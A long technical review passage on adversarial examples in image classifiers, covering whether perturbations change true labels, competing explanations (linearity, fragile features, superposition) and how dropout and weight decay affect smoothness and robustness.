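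MNIST with ε = 0.3 or 0.4 is an extreme case, because experimenters rarely allow such large changes to photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it at the usual ε of 8/255. It correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the altered versions of the other 2,629. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For example, both might label an altered image of a deer as a horse.

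If people labelled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy under this attack would be about 90%. A network that scored higher would have to give the official label to some images that people no longer read that way. When Bartoldson and colleagues left out the images that the attack can make invalid, their network's score rose to 79.49%.

The figure of 727 is rough because only three people, all from the research team, rated the images. They also misread some of the unaltered photographs, so the attack did not cause every invalid image. The attack searched for images that fool the network, not people, so some of the remaining 7,371 balls may contain images that people would relabel. The result also depends on which network an attack targets. Earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary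 ones.

Similar cases occur among the counterexamples that verifiers find. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), call a counterexample a false positive if an expert would accept the network's new answer. The expert can accept several classes for one image, such as both 0 and 6 for a badly written 0. They ran α,β-CROWN on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and used a panel of other networks in place of the expert, accepting any class that about 30% of the panel chose. They also checked counterexamples by hand for one network on each dataset, at ε = 0.03. On MNIST, 79 of 695 counterexamples were false positives, or 11.4% (the paper prints 12.86%, which doesn't match its counts). On CIFAR-10, 35 of 615 were false positives, or 5.7%.

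This ε, 0.03, is a tenth of the smaller ε that Tramèr and colleagues used on digits. A change that small is very unlikely to have turned one clear digit into another. More likely, many of the original images already looked like two digits, as with the 0 that could pass for a 6. For such an image, more than one answer may be right however small ε is.

### Choosing the neighbourhood

One reply is to make the assumption part of the definition. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts a change as adversarial only if it leaves the true label the same. Like the error-region definition, this requires true labels for the altered images, and nobody has labelled them. The user therefore still has to choose a region where the true class is probably constant.

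Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, object to using the same ε for every input. Suppose the inputs are numbers, with positive examples at 0 and 10 and a negative one at 1. An ε above 0.5 makes the balls around 0 and 1 overlap, so no classifier can be correct and robust at both points. A smaller ε avoids this but is far too small at 10, where the nearest negative example is 9 away. They therefore define the region around x as all points closer to x than to any example of the other class. The region around 0 is all numbers below 0.5, and the region around 10 is all numbers above 5.5.

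The matching classifier gives each point the class of the nearest possible data point. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that requiring robustness on these regions does not reduce accuracy below that of the best possible classifier. They also prove that no equally accurate classifier can be robust on strictly larger regions around every input. A program can approach this ideal by taking a vote among the k nearest training examples, provided k grows faster than the logarithm of the number of examples.

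Adaptive regions solve the problem of overlapping balls, but they still depend on a norm and on the available data. Every MNIST test digit is at least 0.812 from every training digit of another class. A copy of a test digit altered by at most 0.4 is therefore at least 0.412 from those training digits, so it is closer to its original than to any of them. If the available data are the MNIST training digits, the adaptive regions contain all the digits edited by hand at 0.4, including the 88% that people relabelled. The regions would shrink if the data also included shifted, rotated and faint digits.

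Huang and colleagues also suggest defining the region by manipulations that a person knows are harmless, such as scratches, a change in the weather or a slightly different camera angle. Such a region can extend far outside a small ball, because shifting a photograph by one pixel can change many of its pixel values a great deal. It can also exclude the faint strokes that turn one digit into another. Choosing the manipulations requires knowledge of the task, and each one still needs a limit, since a 6 turned far enough becomes a 9. The fixed steps that DLV takes in practice are less like the changes a driver or a camera might encounter.

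The simplest reply is to use a smaller ε, which makes label changes rarer. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports human trials in which people were poor at detecting small changes but often noticed those of 8/255. The paper suggests that 8/255 may be too large for a convincing attack and that smaller changes are more dangerous because a human operator would miss them. But a person can notice noise on a picture of a horse and still see the horse, so noticing a change does not mean relabelling the image. A smaller ε also weakens the guarantee. Even at 8/255, the ball excludes a uniform brightening by 10 grey levels, which would rarely change what a person sees.

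For images that were ambiguous before perturbation, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues kept ε the same but let the network give any class that the panel had accepted for the original image. They searched only for counterexamples classified outside that set. On the MNIST network they had checked by hand, the share of false positives fell from 11.4% to 3.2%.

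## Whether trained networks are smooth near their data

Applied to networks, the local smoothness assumption is that a network gives the same class to every image in a small ball around a photograph. This may fail even where the true class is constant throughout the ball, because ordinary training checks only the examples themselves. The assumption needs a definite radius to mean anything, since every image off the decision boundary has some ball around it, perhaps a tiny one, in which the network's class is constant. A useful test is whether the class stays the same under every change too small for people to notice.

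### Why researchers expected smoothness

Kernel methods, an older family of classifiers, have a kind of smoothness built in. They compare a new input x with stored training examples x₁, …, x_m and add up weighted votes:

s(x) = α₁·k(x, x₁) + … + α_m·k(x, x_m).

Training sets the weights α, and the kernel k measures similarity. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which the RBF classifiers for fours and fives also used. It is local, meaning it equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls to about 0.000004 when they are 5σ apart. Its slope never exceeds 0.61/σ, so moving x by a tenth of σ changes each vote by at most about 6% of its weight. Nearby inputs therefore get similar scores by construction, although the class can still change if the weights are large compared with the margin.

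A local kernel can't generalise to inputs far from every training example. Two photographs of one car from different angles may be far apart in pixel space, so a label for the first has almost no influence on the score of the second. Szegedy and colleagues cite an argument that the many layers of a deep network let it classify images in regions that contain no training examples. They point out that this argument relies on the assumption that the network behaves well close to the training examples, so every image within some small ε of a training image should get a high probability of the correct class.

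### The 2013 experiment

To test whether trained networks are smooth near their data, Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS to search for the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted class. They tried this on small networks for handwritten digits, on AlexNet (an early deep network for general photographs) and on a car detector built on a network with about a billion parameters. They measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

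One of the digit networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, classified every training digit correctly and got 1.64% of the test digits wrong. Distortions averaging 0.058 were enough to make it misclassify all the training digits. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the same digits, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. Smoothness therefore failed even around the training points, where Huang and colleagues claim that regularisation provides it. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 randomly chosen photographs was 0.0065, or about 1.7 grey levels.

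Szegedy and colleagues then gave the altered images to other networks. When they altered the training digits to fool the 100-unit network, a similar network with 200 units per layer misclassified 6.6% of them. The 100-unit network misclassified 20.3% of the digits altered to fool the 200-unit network. Three linear classifiers misclassified between 14% and 29% of the digits altered to fool the 100-unit network, but they already misclassified between 7% and 21% of the unaltered digits, so the alterations account for only part of those errors.

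A cleaner test split the training digits in half. Networks A and B, which differ in size, trained on one half, and network C, which has the same design as A, trained on the other. All three misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test digits.

| Change to the test digits | Distortion | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made to fool A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made to fool B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
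| Made to fool C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made to fool A, then enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made to fool B, then enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made to fool C, then enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Few adversarial examples made with the smallest distortion that fools the original network also fool a network trained on different digit images. Enlarging the same changes to a distortion of 0.1 makes between 22% and 50% of the examples fool the second network, while noise of that size has almost no effect. An explanation of adversarial examples has to account for these results, as well as for how close the examples are to the original images.

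### Isolated pockets or broad regions

Szegedy and colleagues explained adversarial examples as pockets of very low probability that are dense, like the rational numbers. Random noise can't test this explanation, because it misses nearby flat boundaries as well as pockets. The table above is evidence against tiny pockets. Making a change 1.6 times longer should carry it past a tiny pocket, but the enlarged changes still fooled their original network every time. There is also no obvious reason why networks trained on different digits should have pockets in the same places.

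In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed nearly the opposite explanation, that networks are fragile because they are too linear. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, and engineers choose ReLUs because they make training easier. In a linear score w·x, the most damaging change within an L-infinity distance of ε moves every input by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. If the n weights have an average size of m, this change moves the score by ε·m·n.

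Suppose the weights all have size 0.1 and ε is one grey level, 1/255. Each input number then contributes about 0.0004. These contributions add up to 3,072 × 0.1/255, or about 1.2, for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, and to about 59 for the 150,528 numbers that VGG16 takes as input. With random signs, most of the contributions would cancel, leaving typical totals of about 0.02 and 0.15.

If networks behave in this way, a single step along the sign of the loss gradient should often be enough to fool them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST with ε = 0.25. After the step, a linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the images, and a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%. When they varied ε for one image of a 4, the scores changed almost linearly and the wrong classes persisted over wide ranges of ε, as one would expect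 if the errors occupy broad regions rather than small pockets.

The linear account also offers an explanation for transfer. Different networks may learn roughly the weights that a linear classifier would learn from the same task, and so be vulnerable to changes in the same directions. When the maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A shallow network of local RBF units agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of such cases, far more than the one in nine expected from choosing among the wrong classes at random. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that the RBF network also has a linear component, but accept that linearity does not explain every shared mistake.

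The same RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, so its local kernel did not keep the predicted class constant. But its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits, while the maxout network was 97.6% confident in its mistakes. The local kernel gave the RBF network a useful warning signal but made it much less accurate. Attempts to train deeper networks with enough of this behaviour to resist the attack ended in high training error.

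Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers fit this account less well. The sum ε·m·n grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score of the unaltered image if the weights stay the same size. Enlarging the digits hardly lowered the change per pixel needed to fool their digit classifier, and their classifier for half-noise images was very robust despite having 10,000 inputs. Small changes add up in a linear classifier, but something else must determine whether their total is large compared with the margin.

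Later measurements support a mostly linear picture, with some exceptions. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas et al., 2020), a review, describes the loss around a typical image as nearly flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. These curved directions are similar from image to image, as are the directions that lead straight to the boundary. This similarity helps explain universal perturbations, which are single patterns that change a network's answer when added to most images. Such patterns would be very surprising if every image had its own unrelated pockets.

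### Predictive but fragile features

The shared directions may reflect something in the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function g that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·g(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an adversary changes each x within its neighbourhood to make y·g(x) as small as possible.

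The images of vertical and horizontal lines contain one feature of each kind. Scaled brightness is 1 for every vertical line and −1 for every horizontal one, so its usefulness is 1, the highest possible. An L2 change of 0.2 can move it by 2, which lowers the average to −1. The orientation score also has a usefulness of 1, but the same change can lower it only to 0.64. Minimising average error does not favour orientation over brightness, because the two are equally useful. On this view, a network trained on photographs becomes fragile because it learns patterns that really predict the class but can be reversed by small changes.

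Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such patterns exist in CIFAR-10:

1. They took each training image, say of a dog, and picked a new class at random, say "cat".
2. They made a small change that caused an ordinary network to classify the image as a cat.
3. They labelled the result "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered ones with their true labels.

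The new network got 63.3% of the test images right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. Since the visible content no longer predicted the labels, the network must have learned mainly from the small changes, and what it learned also applied to real photographs. In a harder version, each class was given one fixed wrong label, so all altered dogs might be labelled "cat". A network that relied on what people recognise in the images would then give wrong answers at test time, but accuracy was still 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

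Fragile features also explain transfer, since two networks trained on similar photographs would find the same ones. In support of this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. Adversarial examples for the original network most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

It is less clear what the fragile patterns look like. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are small parts of features people use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful features at all. If they were, it argues, a network should be able to learn good representations of images from them alone.

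Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that fragile features cause every adversarial example, and they cite a construction by Nakkiran of examples that fool one network but not others with the same design. When Crawford and colleagues trained new networks on relabelled examples of this kind, accuracy was 11.3% and 7.8%, about the level of guessing. The random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts normally used in training returned 86% of these examples to their original class, whereas 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong one. The unstable examples, which Crawford and colleagues call bugs, resemble the pockets of the 2013 conjecture.

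To find out how common bugs are, they attacked a ResNet-50, a standard image network, and measured how much each successful change affected the average output of four copies trained from different random starting weights. A score of 1 means the change affects the copies as much as replacing the image with a real one of the other class. The last column of the table counts changes that score below 0.1.

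| ε | Accuracy under attack | Successful changes that hardly affect the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

At 8/255, nearly every successful attack exploits something the copies share, which supports the features account. But the robustness radius depends only on the nearest adversarial example, and most of the closest ones seem to be bugs. Some of these may not be true bugs, because a change of one grey level can have less effect on any network. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between bugs and features.

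### Crowded features and oversized classes

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that small changes can affect so many features at once because of superposition, the storage of more features in a layer than it has dimensions. The directions that represent the features then can't all be at right angles to each other, so activating one slightly activates others. Suppose that one feature's direction overlaps by 0.1 with those of 50 others. Activating one of the 50 at strength 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the first feature, but activating all 50 at that strength adds 0.5. Interference is negligible on ordinary images because they activate few features at once, but an adversary can alter an image to activate many.

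Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability to small input changes generally rose with it. They could not control superposition directly in real image networks, but an indirect measure suggests that robustly trained versions of a ResNet-18 have less of it.

This account overlaps with the earlier ones. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), linearity makes gradient attacks possible and interference determines which directions are sensitive. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that robust training discards fragile features and so leaves the network fewer features to pack in. On artificial data whose robust and fragile features were known, robust training dropped exactly the fragile ones.

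Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look instead at the whole set of images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the confidence passed 90%. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples of a class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of the class. Their explanation for adversarial examples is that a set extending in so many directions comes close to every image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust.

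The correlation is informative, but the explanation has two weaknesses. First, the random starting images vary in all 3,072 dimensions, so if a short move is enough to reach high confidence, the end points will vary in nearly as many. The high dimension may therefore partly be another measure of the fragility it is meant to explain. Second, the distances in the simplified model are too large. In it, a random image is at an L2 distance of about 7 (a squared distance of about 50) from a full-dimensional class, while changing every pixel value by 8/255 moves an image an L2 distance of only 1.7.

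None of these accounts is generally accepted. Gorton and Lewis write that there is no consensus on the mechanism, and in August 2026 *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* still called the origins of adversarial examples an open area of research. The evidence is strongest that fragile features are one major cause, because the relabelling experiment is hard to explain without them. The evidence is weakest that tiny pockets are the main cause, though something like them accounts for some of the failures at very short distances.

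### Ordinarily trained networks in 2025 and 2026

Although the cause is uncertain, networks trained without a robustness objective, including large recent ones, clearly still change their answers when their inputs change by a few grey levels. The table adds measurements from *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025), which tested CLIP and two larger open versions of it. These models classify a photograph by matching it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog".

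| Network | Test images | Accuracy, unaltered | ε | Accuracy under attack | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 8/255 | 0.7% | Crawford and colleagues |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 94.78% | 8/255 | 0% | Salvatore and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 76.4% | 2/255 | 0.0% | Abad Rocamora and colleagues |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 77.2% | 2/255 | 0.0% | Abad Rocamora and colleagues |
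| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | ImageNet | 77.8% | 2/255 | 0.0% | Abad Rocamora and colleagues |

How smooth a network looks depends heavily on ε. The ResNet-50 still classified two thirds of the images correctly when ε was one grey level, so it is fairly smooth at that scale, but it misclassified almost all of them when ε was three grey levels.

CLIP's text encoder is fragile too. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues used the smallest of the three models to sort news articles by topic, changing one character per article lowered its accuracy from 74.4% to 44.7%.

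Models that answer questions about pictures have the same problem to varying degrees. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that attacks on the image lowered LLaVA's accuracy by up to 36 percentage points and Llama 3.2 Vision's by about 10, although LLaVA remained more accurate at every attack strength. Llama's smaller loss may be partly due to a weak search for adversarial images.

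More data and larger models do help with other kinds of change. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, with visible alterations such as geometric masks, pasted objects and artistic renderings. The share of correctly classified images that became misclassified when altered fell by about 3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data and about 13 for the same increase in model size. The best model, DINOv2-G, misclassified 10.3% of them. Because the alterations weren't tailored to the model under test, these figures are closer to a risk on unusual images than to pointwise robustness. Under worst-case changes of two grey levels, the largest of the three CLIP models did no better than the smallest.

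## What dropout and weight decay do to smoothness and robustness

Huang and colleagues claim that dropout makes a classifier smoother near its training points. Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020) make a similar claim in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*. They write that dropout makes a network more robust to small input changes by randomly masking hidden activations, and that weight decay discourages large changes in output by keeping the weights small. But they also write that the effect of such methods on smoothness is "poorly understood".

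The claim conflates two properties: scores that change slowly as the input changes, and a large robustness radius. Dropout could produce slowly changing scores without enlarging the radius.

### The penalty hidden in dropout

With dropout, each training step works as follows:

1. For every unit in a chosen layer, the program decides at random whether to keep the unit, with probability p, or to drop it.
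2. It sets the output of each dropped unit to zero and divides the output of each kept unit by p, so that the average output stays the same.
3. It computes the loss from these altered outputs and adjusts the weights to lower it.
4. It makes a fresh random choice for the next step.

After training, the program keeps every unit and stops rescaling.

For a linear model with squared loss and dropout on its inputs, we can work out the average loss exactly. Let kᵢ be 1 if the program keeps input i and 0 if it drops it. The output is the sum of the terms wᵢxᵢkᵢ/p. Its average is w·x, the output without dropout. The variance of kᵢ/p is p(1 − p)/p² = (1 − p)/p, and the choices are independent, so the variance of the output is (1 − p)/p times the sum of the wᵢ²xᵢ². An average squared error equals the squared error of the average plus the variance, which gives

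average loss = (y − w·x)² + ((1 − p)/p) · (w₁²x₁² + … + w_n²x_n²).

Take weights (3, 1), input (1, 2) and p = 0.5. The penalty is 1 · (3² + 2²) = 13. If the target y is 5, the model is exactly right without dropout, and the four equally likely choices confirm the figure:

| Inputs kept | Altered input | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (2, 4) | 10 | 25 |
| First only | (2, 0) | 6 | 1 |
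| Second only | (0, 4) | 4 | 1 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 25 |

The squared errors average 52/4 = 13.

In *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, Zhang and Xu (2022) prove the same formula for dropout on the last hidden layer of a deep network, with hidden activations in place of the inputs. They also trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits with this penalty instead of dropout. Test accuracy was above 88%, about the same as with dropout, compared with 79% for a network with neither.

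The dropout penalty depends on wᵢxᵢ, the amount each input contributes to the score, while weight decay depends only on wᵢ. Suppose the score for the input (1, 2) has to be 5 and the decision boundary is at zero. The dropout penalty is smallest when both inputs contribute equally, with weights (2.5, 1.25), which gives an L2 radius of 1.79, compared with 1.58 for weights (3, 1). If the input is (1, 0.1) and the score is the same, equal contributions require weights of 2.5 and 25, and the radius is only 0.2. Weight decay would give weights of about 4.95 and 0.495, with a radius of 1.0. Dropout on the inputs can therefore raise or lower the radius, depending on how large the inputs are.

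*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) gives a more general result for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression. To a first approximation, dropout is equivalent to an L2 penalty on the weights after the inputs are rescaled. In logistic regression, it favours features that are rare but useful. An adversary can exploit a rare feature with a large weight by switching it on. An adversary can also exploit a pixel that is black in every training image. Such a pixel adds nothing to the dropout penalty or to the gradient of the loss, so its weight stays at its random starting value, whereas weight decay would shrink it towards zero.

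*Machine Learning's Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (2020) proves that, for generalised linear models, dropping input features is the best strategy in a game against an adversary who chooses a probability distribution. Pointwise robustness instead requires protection against the worst change to a particular image.

### Dropout inside a deep network

Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, extend the analysis to dropout on any hidden layer and any smooth loss. Dropout adds random noise to the layer's activations h₁, h₂, and so on. The noise averages zero, so its first-order effects on the loss cancel out. The second-order effects leave a penalty of approximately

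((1 − p)/2p) · [h₁² · ∂²loss/∂h₁² + h₂² · ∂²loss/∂h₂² + …].

For a linear model with squared loss, the second derivative is 2wⱼ², which gives the earlier formula again. (The paper leaves out the ½ and has a sign slip that would make the penalty negative.)

Wei and colleagues then simplify the second derivative for cross-entropy. With two classes and confidence c in one of them, the penalty becomes

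((1 − p)/2p) · c(1 − c) · [h₁² · (∂m/∂h₁)² + h₂² · (∂m/∂h₂)² + …],

where m is the difference between the two scores. Dropout therefore does favour a kind of stability at the training examples, since the penalty is small when the score difference depends little on any one hidden unit.

Two features of this formula weaken the link with pointwise robustness. One is the factor c(1 − c), which is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 but only 0.000036 at 0.999964, the confidence with which Huang and colleagues' network classified the original 80 sign. At that confidence on a training image, the penalty on the network's slopes there is about 7,000 times weaker than at 0.5. The formula assumes small noise, though, and dropping half the units may reduce the confidence enough to restore some of the penalty.

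The derivatives in the dropout penalty are with respect to hidden activations, not pixels. Suppose a single hidden unit computes max(x, 0) in one network and max(100x − 99, 0) in another, and the output is three times the unit's activation. At x = 1 the unit outputs 1 in both networks, so with squared loss and p = 0.5 the dropout penalty is 9 in both. But the slope of the output with respect to x is 3 in the first network and 300 in the second. Dropout on the hidden unit therefore doesn't discourage the steeper function at this example, though other training examples may rule it out.

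Dropout also has an implicit effect, because randomly choosing which inputs to keep makes the weight updates noisy. With 3,072 inputs there are 2³⁰⁷² possible choices, too many to average over, so a program normally uses one random choice per example at each step. To isolate the effect of the noise, Wei and colleagues averaged the loss over several random choices per step, which reduces the noise without changing the expected loss. Language models trained this way on small collections of text made worse predictions, and adding matching noise to the updates restored their performance.

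Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, shows the size of each effect. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of under a million words, the best perplexity was about 120 without dropout and 112.0 with well-tuned L2 regularisation. The explicit penalty alone lowered it to 84.5, and the penalty with artificial noise lowered it to 73.0, slightly better than the 73.8 of real dropout. On a collection of 103 million words, averaging over two or four choices did no harm, so the implicit effect had disappeared.

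These experiments show that the analysis describes dropout well, but they measured prediction, not sensitivity to inputs. Zhang and Xu likewise found that dropout leads to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights hardly alter the loss. Flat minima can lead to smoothness in the input. In the first layer, changing the image x by δ has the same effect as changing the weight matrix W by some ΔW with ΔW·x = W·δ, so a network that tolerates small changes to its weights should tolerate some changes to the image's pixels. Zimmer and Karame (2025) report in *Tuning for Two Adversaries* that sharpness in the weights and curvature in the input are correlated in their networks. However, cross-entropy is nearly flat wherever the confidence is close to 1, even though a decision boundary can be nearby.

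### Why smaller slopes may not help

Even if dropout or weight decay makes the scores change more slowly, the robustness radius may not grow. For a linear classifier, the L2 radius at a point is the size of the score divided by the norm of the weights. With score 3a + 4b − 5, the radius at (3, 1) is 8/5 = 1.6. Halving the weights and the bias gives 1.5a + 2b − 2.5, which halves the Lipschitz constant but leaves every input's class unchanged. The score at (3, 1) is now 4 and the weight norm is 2.5, so the radius is still 1.6.

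If L is the Lipschitz constant of a deep network's list of scores, the predicted class can't change within a distance of margin/(√2·L) from the input, a result that *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) credits to Tsuzuku and colleagues. Halving the weights and biases of the last layer halves both the margin and L, so this guaranteed distance stays the same. A smaller Lipschitz constant therefore increases the distance only if the margin doesn't shrink by the same factor or more.

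*Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) calculates that a larger variance in the weights raises the expected Lipschitz constant, and infers that it lowers robustness. This inference doesn't account for the margins, which larger weights can also raise.

The inference is sound when the minimum score on the training examples is fixed. A support vector machine for separable data requires every training example to score at least 1 on the correct side of the boundary, then minimises the weight norm. Under this constraint, a smaller norm means a larger distance to the boundary. Yang and colleagues note that for linear classifiers a bound on the norm goes together with a large margin, but that their neural networks behaved differently.

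Cross-entropy sets no target for the scores, because the loss on a correctly classified example keeps falling as they grow. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) found that the steepest slope of a small network at its training examples grew 63-fold during training. They saw similar growth with squared error, so cross-entropy cannot be the whole cause. Weight decay restrains this growth, but part of that effect may come only from limiting the scale of the scores.

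Dropout can also change the scale. Its original form doesn't rescale the kept units during training, but multiplies all activations by p after training. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) points out that this also multiplies the layer's Lipschitz constant by p.

### Measured smoothness

Khromov and Singh trained ResNet20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with six dropout rates from 0 to 0.4. They measured the largest slope of the network's output at any training image, which is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. This bound fell as the dropout rate rose. In a separate series with eight strengths of weight decay from 0 to 0.0025, it also fell as weight decay increased, with a little noise.

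This is direct evidence that both methods reduce the steepest slope at the training images. The measurement covers only the images, not their neighbourhoods, but when Khromov and Singh included adversarially altered images elsewhere in the paper, the bound rose only slightly. A bigger problem is that the maximum depends on a single image. For ResNets, they found that a few images have far steeper slopes than the rest, so a lower maximum may be weak evidence about a typical image. The slopes alone also don't show how much of the fall is a change of scale.

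Yang and colleagues measured local Lipschitz constants instead. For each test image, they searched within an L-infinity distance of 0.031 for the point that gave the largest ratio of change in the scores to change in the image, then averaged these ratios over the test images. They compared networks trained with and without dropout, using ordinary training and three methods that train on worst-case changes to the images: adversarial training, robust self-training and TRADES, which has a setting β for how strongly it enforces smoothness. The dropout rate was 0.5 on SVHN and 0.2 on CIFAR-10.

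| Training method | SVHN, without → with dropout | CIFAR-10, without → with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 149.82 → 152.38 | 425.71 → 384.48 |
| Adversarial training | 16.51 → 11.68 | 26.23 → 31.59 |
| Robust self-training | 23.17 → 17.59 | 23.80 → 34.45 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 10.15 → 4.99 | 22.42 → 14.69 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 5.20 → 3.30 | 13.05 → 8.13 |

The constant fell with dropout in seven of the ten comparisons, although the paper states at one point that dropout lowers it for all methods. With ordinary training, dropout made almost no difference on SVHN and lowered the constant by about 10% on CIFAR-10. Switching from ordinary to adversarial training lowered it by about 90% or more on both datasets.

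### Measured robustness

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded in 2014 that dropout does not significantly reduce a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples. Their maxout network, a kind normally trained with dropout, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. The paper gives no comparable figure for a network trained without dropout, so this result shows that dropout is not enough to prevent such errors, but not that it has no effect. Huang and colleagues' networks, which contain dropout layers, support the same limited conclusion.

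Goodfellow and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the pixels during training. The error on adversarially altered digits was 86.2% when they raised or lowered each pixel at random by 0.25, and 90.4% when they drew the noise uniformly between −0.25 and 0.25. They attribute these high error rates to random noise averaging zero along any given direction, so that most noisy copies are no harder to classify than the original. The same explanation probably applies to dropout, whose noise is also random and rarely lines up with the direction an adversary would choose.

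Yang and colleagues' experiment does compare matching networks. The next table gives accuracy under attack on the test and training images, with the training accuracy calculated from the gaps they report between the two.

| Training method | SVHN, test | SVHN, training | CIFAR-10, test | CIFAR-10, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.7% → 1.5% | 3.5% → 2.7% | 0% → 0% | 0% → – |
| Adversarial training | 54.2% → 57.9% | 79.9% → 64.4% | 43.5% → 43.1% | 93.5% → 87.1% |
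| Robust self-training | 51.4% → 55.2% | 87.4% → 66.5% | 41.8% → 40.2% | 85.3% → 73.3% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 54.4% → 62.4% | 87.7% → 70.3% | 46.6% → 49.0% | 94.3% → 84.0% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 58.1% → 63.2% | 82.0% → 69.2% | 48.6% → 52.3% | 91.2% → 78.8% |

With ordinary training, dropout did not improve robustness on either dataset. On CIFAR-10 it made the network smoother, lowering the local Lipschitz constant by 10%, but accuracy under attack at this ε stayed at zero.

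With the robust methods, dropout usually raised accuracy under attack on the test images, by as much as 8 percentage points, but always lowered it on the training images, by between 6 and 21 points. The drop on training images is the opposite of what Huang and colleagues' claim suggests, since the claim is about the surroundings of training points. Dropout seems to help robustness here the same way it helps ordinary accuracy, by reducing overfitting. A network trained on worst-case changes can overfit to the changes around its training images, and dropout makes more of the robustness carry over to new images. An ordinarily trained network has hardly any robustness to carry over.

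*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) also found that dropout barely changed the share of successful attacks. The study trained networks with one to five hidden layers to classify computer traffic as harmless or malicious, with a dropout rate of 0.5 or none, and attacked them with three gradient-based methods. The share of successful attacks was slightly lower with dropout for the five-layer network, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped heavily. Depth had a larger effect, with attacks succeeding more often on deeper networks.

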